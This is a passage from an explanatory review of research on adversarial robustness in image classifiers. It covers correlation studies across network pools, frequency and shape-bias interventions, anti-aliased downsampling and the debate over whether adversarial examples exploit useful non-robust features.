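Gavrikov and Keuper also calculated the correlations separately for adversarially trained networks and for the rest. The two groups often followed unrelated trends, and for some measures the correlation reversed. A link found only among adversarially trained networks may therefore not hold for networks trained in other ways. Adversarially trained networks are also much more alike than the rest, since they differ mainly in the norm and size of the attack used in training. This can make correlations among them look too strong,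 as with Subramanian and colleagues' ResNet-50s.

Small groups can also make a moderate correlation look absent. To test whether a correlation is significant, Gavrikov and Keuper shuffle one set of values many times and count how often the shuffled data give a stronger correlation than the real data. To be significant at the 5% level, a coefficient must reach roughly 0.3 with 48 networks and about 0.65 with ten. Their summary charts show every correlation that fails the test as zero, so a zero for a small subgroup may actually be a moderate correlation.

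### Thousands of networks adapted to new tasks

ImageNet classification is a narrow basis for claims about generalisation. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) studied transfer to other tasks by further training nine ImageNet-trained architectures on 36 datasets, producing over 31,000 networks. The study varied the amount of data, the length and speed of training, how the images were altered, and whether the whole network or only its last layer was trained.

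The 36 datasets form ten tasks. The datasets within a task have the same classes but different kinds of image, such as product photographs and clip art. A network trained on one dataset can therefore be tested on both familiar and shifted images. This gives 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets.

Wenzel and colleagues first used factor analysis to find out how many separate qualities their 16 scores measured. The scores cover classification error, log-likelihood (how much probability the network gives the right answer), calibration error, error under two attacks, and a measure of whether predictions differ systematically between groups of images. They calculated these for familiar and shifted images and, apart from the attacks, for corrupted ones. Factor analysis describes each score c_i as a mixture of a few hidden factors f:

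$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k$$

The weights λ, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two scores is approximately the sum of the products of their loadings. For example, if clean error and adversarial error both have a loading of 0.9 on one factor and zero on the others, their correlation is about 0.81. If calibration error depends only on a different factor, its correlation with both is about zero.

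Each hidden factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it explains. An eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the variation in a single score. Wenzel and colleagues kept the four factors that reached this level, then rotated them to make the loadings easier to interpret. The rotation doesn't change how well the factors fit the data.

| Factor | Scores that depend on it most |
|---|---|
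| 1 | Classification error, log-likelihood and adversarial error, including the versions for corrupted images |
| 2 | Scores on shifted images only |
| 3 | Calibration error |
| 4 | Differences between groups of images |

Adversarial error therefore correlates with clean error, but hardly at all with the part of performance specific to shifted images. Calibration is largely unrelated to both, which agrees with the weak link between robustness and calibration in the pool of 326 networks.

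However, the factor analysis seems vulnerable to the problem in the invented example. A ResNet-50 gets about 3% of familiar images wrong in a task about car seats and 89% wrong in one about cells under a microscope. Attacks can only add to these errors, so clean and adversarial error would rise together across tasks even if they were unrelated among networks trained for the same task. Wenzel and colleagues warn against pooling datasets for this reason when they discuss correlations, but they don't mention any correction for it when they describe the factor analysis.

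### Why adversarial accuracy added almost nothing

For their main results, Wenzel and colleagues calculate Spearman's coefficient separately for each of the 172 dataset pairs instead of pooling them, then average the coefficients so that every task has equal weight. Clean error was the best predictor of error on shifted images, with an average correlation of 0.49. Error on corrupted images predicted it almost as well, at 0.44.

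To find out what another score adds, they fit a line that predicts shifted error from clean error, much as Taori and colleagues do. They then correlate the other score with the residuals, the part of shifted error that the line does not predict. For corrupted images, this correction reduced the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.01. Adversarial error also added little or nothing, and they conclude that attacks do not resemble natural distribution shifts.

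The size of the attacks makes this conclusion much weaker for adversarial error. The ℓ2 budgets were 0.001 and 0.02. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even the larger budget, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 0.00005, or a seventy-fifth of one brightness level in a standard image file. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of about 6, some 300 times as much. (These figures assume pixel values between 0 and 1.)

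Attacks this small probably leave most answers unchanged, so adversarial error is close to clean error. The residuals from a line fitted to clean error have no linear correlation with clean error, so a nearly identical adversarial score must add almost nothing, even if robustness to stronger attacks is related to performance under natural shifts. The pool can't reveal such a relation because it has no highly robust networks. None of the nine starting networks had adversarial training, and the further training didn't include any.

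Adversarial error may contain some information of its own, since it carried over from familiar to shifted images better than any other score. Calibration carried over worst, and its link with accuracy changed from task to task. Good calibration on familiar images went with good accuracy on shifted images in a task with photographs of wild animals, but with poor accuracy in a task with satellite images.

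Taori and colleagues' correction for clean accuracy needs a reliable line between clean and shifted accuracy, so these results also limit where it can be used. Some of the 172 pairs show a clear upward trend, but many do not. In those, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differ widely on shifted images, all the networks fail on shifted images, or the points show no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never found a downward trend, so choosing the network with the best clean accuracy remains a sensible default, though testing on a second shifted dataset was a better guide.

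### What each study holds fixed

| Study | Same for all compared networks | What varies | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues, full pool | Test images | Architecture, training data, training method | About a dozen of 326 |
| Hesse and colleagues, matched pairs | Architecture, approximately | Mainly adversarial training | 11 |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | Architecture, training images, test preparation | Training method | One of several groups |
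| Wenzel and colleagues | Training and test datasets within each correlation | Architecture, further training | None |

The full pool of 326 networks is useful for predicting the other properties of a network picked from a public library for its high robustness score. It is a poor guide to what adversarial training does, since so few of the networks were trained that way. The matched pairs address that question more directly, but there are only 11 of them, and different teams trained them in different ways. The ResNet-50s allow the fairest comparison of training methods, though the results may not apply to other architectures. The thousands of adapted networks cover the widest range of shifts but provide very little evidence about strong robustness.

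These differences can reverse a result, as they do for the correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy. That correlation is positive (0.26) across the 326 networks and stronger across the convolutional networks alone, but it is strongly negative across the 48 ResNet-50s, which are also convolutional. Four networks from the larger pool show how both correlations can hold.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Shape bias |
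|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained | 0.77 | 0.73 |

With the same kind of training, ConvNeXt-B is more accurate than ResNet-50 and has a stronger shape bias, so choosing a newer architecture may improve both properties. Within either architecture, adversarial training strengthens the shape bias but lowers accuracy. When many architectures are pooled, the link between shape bias and accuracy mostly reflects differences between architectures, whereas a pool with only one architecture can show only the effect of adversarial training.

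## Does making a network use low frequencies or shapes make it robust?

Making a network rely on low frequencies gives it a little resistance to small attacks and almost none to attacks of the usual size. Making it prefer shapes to textures doesn't reliably improve its robustness to corrupted images. These findings come from experiments that change what a network relies on and then measure its robustness, so they are stronger evidence about causes than comparisons of existing networks.

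### Networks that imitate the visual cortex

Adversarial perturbations rarely mislead people, so some researchers train networks to respond to images as the brain does, which makes the networks more robust. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that such networks are robust partly because they inherit the brain's preference for low frequencies.

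Li and colleagues studied two brain-guided networks, both trained on greyscale images. A ResNet-18 learned to classify CIFAR-10 images and to respond similarly to pairs of images that produced similar activity in a mouse's primary visual cortex. A VGG-19 learned to classify TinyImageNet images and to predict how neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex respond to images. For each test image, the researchers searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that made the network predict a wrong class chosen in advance.

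| Measure | Mouse: ordinary → guided | Monkey: ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Average smallest perturbation | 1.34/255 → 3.09/255 | 1.93/255 → 2.64/255 |
| Half-power frequency | 0.442 → 0.316 | 0.316 → 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency | 0.528 → 0.371 | 0.426 → 0.376 |

The half-power frequency is the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. On CIFAR-10, it was about 14 cycles per image for the ordinary network and 10 for the mouse-guided network. Hybrid images combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, and the reversal frequency is the dividing point at which a network is equally likely to name either picture. It fell from about 8.4 cycles per image in the ordinary network to 5.9 in the mouse-guided network, which means the mouse-guided network favoured the low-frequency picture even when that picture supplied a smaller range of frequencies.

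The proposal fits the mouse results well but the monkey results less well. The monkey-guided network withstood perturbations 37% larger than the ordinary network did, but the frequency content of the attacks barely changed. Li and colleagues note that neurons in the mouse cortex prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and those in the monkey cortex about 16.3, for the image sizes used in the recordings. They suspect that the monkey cortex also supplies robust features that are not low-frequency.

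### Blurring the input

A more direct test is to put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network and train the network behind it. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies a wave pattern with f cycles per pixel by

$$g(f) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

Li and colleagues chose a blur of σ = 1.5 for CIFAR-10, which halves the contrast of patterns with 4 cycles per image and leaves 6% of the contrast of those with 8. The network still classified about 90% of clean images correctly. A second network received images reduced to 512 of their 3,072 principal components, keeping the patterns along which the training images vary most. In photographs these patterns are mostly low-frequency, so the reduction acts much like a blur.

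Li and colleagues report that this preprocessing protected against both attacks and corruptions, and describe the result as on par with specially trained robust networks. As they increased the blur's σ from 1 to 3 pixels, accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, except for those trained specifically for corruptions, most of the robust networks were about as accurate on corrupted images as a network with this preprocessing and the same reversal frequency would be.

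The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks had low reversal frequencies but were less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained networks' low accuracy on clean images, and suggest that some robust features in larger images may not be low-frequency.

Blurring the training images is a different intervention, because the network still receives fine detail after training. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images made networks robust to blur and able to recognise objects from a broader range of frequencies. Such training therefore lets networks use low frequencies but does not necessarily stop them relying on high ones.

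### Low-frequency networks that attacks still defeat

In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s only on low-pass filtered images and compared them with ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the low-pass training images kept patterns with up to about 8 cycles per image.

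| Training | Test images up to 4 cycles | Up to 8 cycles | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.9% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass images | 45.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.8% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 51.7% |

Restoring the high frequencies raised the low-pass network's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so the network evidently made little use of them. PGD still caused it to misclassify almost every image. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, low-pass training gave 0% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training gave 27.8% and 23.3%, respectively.

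The two studies measured robustness differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the benefit of blurring. Li and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that fools the network, while Huang and colleagues measured accuracy under a large perturbation, with a budget of 8/255 in their main attack. An intervention could double the smallest perturbation and still leave accuracy near zero at 8/255. An attacker with that budget could probably fool the mouse-guided network on nearly every image too, because the smallest perturbation that fooled it averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255.

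An attacker can change low frequencies too, so relying on them does not by itself make a network robust. Suppose a classifier compares the average brightness of the left and right halves of an image, which is a very low-frequency feature. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can brighten one half and darken the other, changing the difference by 0.063. Although the classifier ignores fine detail, it is robust only if this difference varies enough between classes: it withstands the attack if the classes typically differ by 0.3, but fails if they differ by 0.02.

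The adversarially trained network was also more accurate than the low-pass network on the coarsest images (57.8% against 45.3%). Both networks relied on low frequencies, but they seem to have learned different patterns from them. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to use shapes.

### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether reliance on particular spatial frequencies explains why brain-guided networks are more robust. They started with seven networks, each trained to classify images while one of its layers imitated activity in one region of the human brain. The regions form the ventral stream, the sequence of brain areas that supports object recognition. Networks were more robust the later their region came in the sequence.

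They also had an unguided network and three controls, one guided by random noise and two by brain responses to the wrong images. They attacked every network with PGD and measured how much of the perturbation fell in each frequency band. They then calculated how the other networks differed from the unguided one on this measure and correlated those differences with the differences in robustness.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
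|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the "human channel") | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The human channel is the frequency band in which noise most disrupts people's recognition of objects. Its correlation with robustness is 0.98, but this comes from ten networks, seven of which form a sequence from early to late brain regions. Any property that changed steadily along that sequence would also correlate strongly with robustness.

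To find out whether these bands cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain guidance and steered them towards particular frequencies. They used *phase scrambling*. Each wave pattern in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark stripes fall. Randomising the phase destroys the structure that a pattern contributes but keeps its strength. For each frequency, a mask M between 0 and 1 determines how much of the original phase φ survives:

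$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

Here φ_r is a random phase and ∠ gives the angle of a complex number. The pattern stays in place where M = 1 and has a random position where M = 0. A network trained on such images can learn about objects only from the intact band.

Shao and colleagues altered 30% of the training images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one. They did not alter the test images. They trained each version of the network, a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes, five times from different random starting points, and attacked it with PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They measured robustness as the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

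| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, especially with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low, as defined by one Gaussian blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low, as defined by a mixture of Gaussian blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
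| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The two Gaussian conditions used blur only to define the masks, so the images were not blurred. These masks kept part of the human channel. If that channel had caused the robustness that earlier researchers obtained by blurring, steering networks directly towards it should have worked better, but it made them worse.

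The spectra of new attacks showed that each bias had made the network rely more on the intended frequency band, so an ineffective intervention probably does not explain why the human-channel bias failed. Filtering the images instead of scrambling them changed reliance less precisely and gave no robustness advantage.

The paper reports slight gains in robustness from steering networks towards low frequencies, but elsewhere describes all the steered networks as comparable to or worse than the ordinary one, so any gain must be small. Steering also shifted reliance towards low frequencies much further than brain guidance had, yet the brain-guided networks gained more robustness. If the shift were the main cause of their gain, steering should have produced a gain at least as large.

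There are several reasons for caution. The strong mixed-blur condition uses four blur widths, each with a probability of 20%, so it seems to have altered 80% of the training images and is not directly comparable with the other strong conditions. Phase scrambling also produces unnatural images, which may harm robustness in ways unrelated to the frequency band. Shao and colleagues changed only the training images, and they acknowledge that building a frequency preference into the architecture might work better. However, a fixed filter also changes the gradients an attacker uses, which makes its effect harder to interpret.

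The experiment shows that a frequency preference can have a correlation of 0.98 with robustness and still lower robustness when researchers impose it. It provides no direct evidence about adversarial training, because none of the networks were adversarially trained.

### Agreeing with people without retraining

Low frequencies do make networks behave more like people in other ways. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images before giving them to trained networks. They used a benchmark of distorted, restyled and outlined pictures that people had classified after seeing each for 200 milliseconds.

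*Error consistency* measures whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. If p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For example, a person and a network that are each right on 72% of images would agree in this sense on about 60% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.38. The table compares people with one version of CLIP, a vision-language network.

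| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring brought the network much closer to people on all three measures, which for accuracy meant a fall of 6 points. The filter that Wolff and colleagues optimised for error consistency also kept mainly low frequencies. They think blurring works because people see little fine detail in such a short time, so a blurred image gives the network roughly the information that the participants had. A filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur.

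This benchmark contains no adversarial attacks, so closer agreement with people on it is not evidence of adversarial robustness. Blurring raised the network's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 by removing most of the competing texture, without changing the network's weights. A high shape bias therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned better features for recognising shapes.

### Does training on shapes help?

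Geirhos and colleagues changed what a network learned by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly kept the shapes but made texture useless for identifying the object. To check that texture no longer helped, they trained networks that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks included the right class in their top five predictions for 70% of ordinary images, but only 10% of the repainted ones.

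A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary images. Training on both kinds of image lowered the ImageNet-C error score from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the preference for shape, since noise and bad weather disturb textures more than outlines.

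However, the network trained only on repainted images handled blur worse than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it relied on sharp edges, which blurring removes, and that paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail. Relying on shape is therefore different from relying on low frequencies, and an intervention that increases one may not increase the other.

Repainting also makes the training images much more varied, which could improve robustness even without a preference for shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by training some networks on edge maps, black-and-white drawings of an image's outlines. Edge maps keep shape and remove texture but don't add varied styles.

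The experiment used ResNet-18s and 20 ImageNet classes. The networks trained first on the altered images, then on a mix of altered images and ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows their answers to 100 images with conflicting shape and texture, and the shape bias those answers imply.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
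|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues say that training on edge maps produced a stronger shape bias than training on repainted photographs. The edge-map network did give more shape answers (46 against 34), but it also gave more texture answers, so its shape bias was lower by the usual ratio. A second test supports their interpretation. When they cut images into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture, the edge-map network's accuracy fell further than the other network's.

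Mummadi and colleagues' main conclusion is that varied style in the training images improves robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. This holds under either measure. Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving accuracy on corrupted images. The network most accurate on corrupted images had the lowest shape bias of the five trained on altered images. The four most accurate networks were all trained on images with varied style.

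The second stage weakens the comparison because it weighted errors on edge maps and repainted photographs differently. Errors on repainted photographs counted fully, but errors on edge maps counted only 1% as much as errors on photographs, because a higher weight reduced clean accuracy. The edge-map networks were therefore under less pressure to keep what they had learned in the first stage, although their preference for shape evidently survived.

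*What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) also found that the variety of styles matters. With a large enough dataset, restyling photographs with other photographs improved accuracy on corrupted images about as much as restyling them with paintings. When each photograph could take its style only from others of the same class, which tend to look more alike, the improvement shrank for two of the three restyling methods.

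Mummadi and colleagues found another sign that a network can cope with corruptions without learning new features. They took the network trained on photographs and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift its internal signals, using images with one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The network had already learned features that survive blurring but had given them little weight.

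All these experiments measured robustness to corruptions, so they don't show whether a preference for shape protects against attacks. But they do suggest that the rise in shape bias Hesse and colleagues saw after adversarial training could be a side effect of that training, just as shape bias seems to be a side effect of restyling.

### Stopping fine detail from posing as coarse detail

A network's architecture can also change how it handles frequencies. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps of an image, often by keeping every second value in each direction. This can cause *aliasing*, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 alternates as fast as possible, but keeping every second value gives 1, 1, which looks like a uniform area. More generally, a wave with ½ − g cycles per pixel becomes identical to one with g cycles per pixel at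 the positions 2n that remain:

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi(\tfrac12 - g)\,2n\big) = \cos(2\pi n - 2\pi g\,2n) = \cos(2\pi g\,2n)$$

An attacker could exploit aliasing by using fine patterns to create false coarse ones deeper in the network. To shrink an internal map without aliasing, *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) takes the map's Fourier transform, discards every frequency that the smaller map cannot represent, and transforms the rest back. A 32-by-32 map, for example, keeps only patterns with fewer than 8 cycles in each direction and becomes a 16-by-16 map. Ordinary blurring before shrinking reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it.

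Removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a tiny budget of 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%, and accuracy on corrupted images only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

The effect was much larger with fast adversarial training, which uses single-step FGSM attacks instead of PGD. This training often leads to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network learns to resist FGSM but stops resisting stronger attacks. Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increased when this happened. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 variant and, in the last column, a wider ResNet, all with a budget of 8/255.

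| FGSM training with | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard downsampling | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard downsampling, stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| Blurring before downsampling | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Frequency-domain downsampling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

The new method was the only type of downsampling that prevented the collapse in both networks. Stopping training early left the wider network about 10 points less accurate under AutoAttack than the new method did, and it hardly protected the smaller one. It also requires testing the network with a stronger attack after each pass through the training data, which takes extra computation, and choosing by hand how large a drop in accuracy should end the training. Blurring reduces aliasing, so if aliasing causes the collapse, it is puzzling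 that blurring failed. Perhaps even a little aliasing is enough for the network to overfit, or perhaps frequency-domain downsampling helps in some other way.

This method prevents confusion between fine and coarse patterns, but it doesn't simply make a network ignore fine detail. The early layers still process the image at full resolution and can record, on a coarser scale, where fine detail occurs.

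The evidence that anti-aliased downsampling makes confidence more informative is much thinner, because it comes from a single robust CIFAR-10 network.

### Sufficient, necessary or a by-product?

Relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust, since the networks trained on low-pass images did so and still failed under attack. It is less certain whether robustness requires this reliance. Scrambling the lowest frequencies during training reduced robustness, but only in networks that had little to begin with, and the monkey-guided network became more robust with hardly any change in the frequencies of the attacks against it. A stronger test would be to train networks adversarially on images whose low frequencies carry no information. If those networks did not become robust, the result would be hard to interpret, because losing so much of the image would also reduce clean accuracy.

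The best explanation for brain-guided networks is that their reliance on low frequencies is mostly a by-product, though it may have a small benefit of its own. The same may be true of adversarial training, if it favours patterns too strong for an attacker to reverse and these are mostly low-frequency. A low-pass filter instead keeps both weak and strong low-frequency patterns.

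## Could the features a network learns be the shared cause?

Adversarial training might affect accuracy, calibration and frequency reliance together because it changes which patterns a network uses. In the best-known version of this idea, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however faint, and that attacks work by reversing the faint ones. A network that stopped using faint patterns would be harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. It would do better or worse on shifted images depending on which patterns the shift damaged.

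The experiments are good evidence that such patterns exist and that ordinary attacks exploit them. In a simple model, the idea also explains most of the links, though its explanation of calibration is the weakest.

### What counts as a robust feature

In this framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *ρ-useful* (for some ρ > 0) if it correlates with the label:

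$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful* if a correlation of at least γ survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps the network on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it mislead the network.

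Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for linear features, which multiply the pixels by weights a and add the results. If ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of that sum across images, then

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

‖a‖_* is the norm of the weights that matches the attack, as in the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues. A feature that varies little between images is fragile, because the attacker's change is large compared with the natural variation.

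Goh calculated the usefulness and robustness of the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. High-frequency directions were less useful and less robust against ℓ2 attacks. No single direction was both clearly useful and fragile, but adding up many weak, fragile directions produced a feature that was both. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task relies on the same kind of combination.

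### Robustness from the training images alone

If fragile features cause vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they recorded g(x), the activations in the network's last layer before the class scores. They then took an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its activations matched:

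$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new image x_r keeps the label of x. It should contain the features of x that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the unrelated image has no systematic connection with the label. Ilyas and colleagues call the set of these images a robust dataset. As a control, they built another dataset the same way using an ordinary network.

The table shows accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images. All the attacks are ℓ2.

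| Training | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained on the robust dataset became far more robust without being attacked during training. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and with a different loss, lowered its accuracy by no more than 2 points. The result also held when the new network's architecture differed from the filter network's, so the images probably did not just encode the filter's weights.

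But the network had only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Ilyas and colleagues attributed some of the loss to poor generalisation and some to the strange appearance of the new images. At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.3% on the robust dataset's training images, 62.5% on unseen images made in the same way and 48.3% on normal test images.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

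A second experiment tested whether fragile features are enough to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class t, and perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network classified it as t. They then labelled the image t, so the training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

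They chose t in two ways. In the *random-label* set, each image gets a random class. In the *next-class* set, all images of one class get the label of the next class in the list, so every dog is labelled "frog". Restricted ImageNet, the larger dataset in the table, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
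| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising. A network that learned from the visible animals in that set would call real dogs "frogs" and get almost every test image wrong. To recognise real frogs, it has to learn from the faint frog-like patterns that the attack added to pictures of dogs, even though the visible dog also predicts the training label.

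The same features could explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a next-class set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, which suggests that they and the ResNet-50 pick up similar fragile features.

### How much of this comes from robust features?

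The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that several of the experiments were replicated and no attempt failed, although two of the people repeating them were initially sceptical.

One worry was that an attack might add traces of robust features to the images. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. The attack can't reverse its sign, but in the random-label set it can make the feature slightly higher on average in images labelled "cat" than in images labelled "dog", and a network could learn from that difference.

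Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on the two CIFAR-10 sets using only ten features known to be robust. After training on the random-label set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage might explain a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. More complex robust features might have leaked more.

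The next-class set gave 6.8% accuracy, below chance, because its robust features indicate the wrong class. The case that fragile features are useful therefore depends mainly on this experiment.

Eric Wallace raised a different objection in the discussion. He found that a network can also learn to classify real images from another network's training errors, or from that network's answers on an unrelated dataset. Learning from mislabelled images therefore doesn't require adversarial attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree and argue that the same mechanism explains each case. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will call some green pictures of horses "frogs", and a second network trained on those answers will learn the association. This helps the second network classify real images only if the association is useful on them,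 so they see Wallace's result as support for their own.

### Attacks that contain no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other attacks exploit something else. He trained ten extra ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that made the target network f choose the class t while the ten others, f_i, kept the correct class y:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

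A perturbation that added real frog features would probably affect all the networks, so this search avoids such features. The attacks still fooled the target at least 98% of the time, but they made a newly trained network choose the same class at most 1.7% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks did so 52% of the time under ℓ∞ and 83% under ℓ2.

Nakkiran then used both kinds of attack to build next-class training sets. The table also includes results from Ilyas and colleagues, including those for a set they made by attacking an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on correct labels shows that a network learned from the perturbations, and accuracy on next-class labels shows that it learned from the visible object.

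| Attack used to make the training set | Correct labels | Next-class labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, on a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about real images from the perturbations that did not transfer. Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs", meaning accidents of one network's weights.

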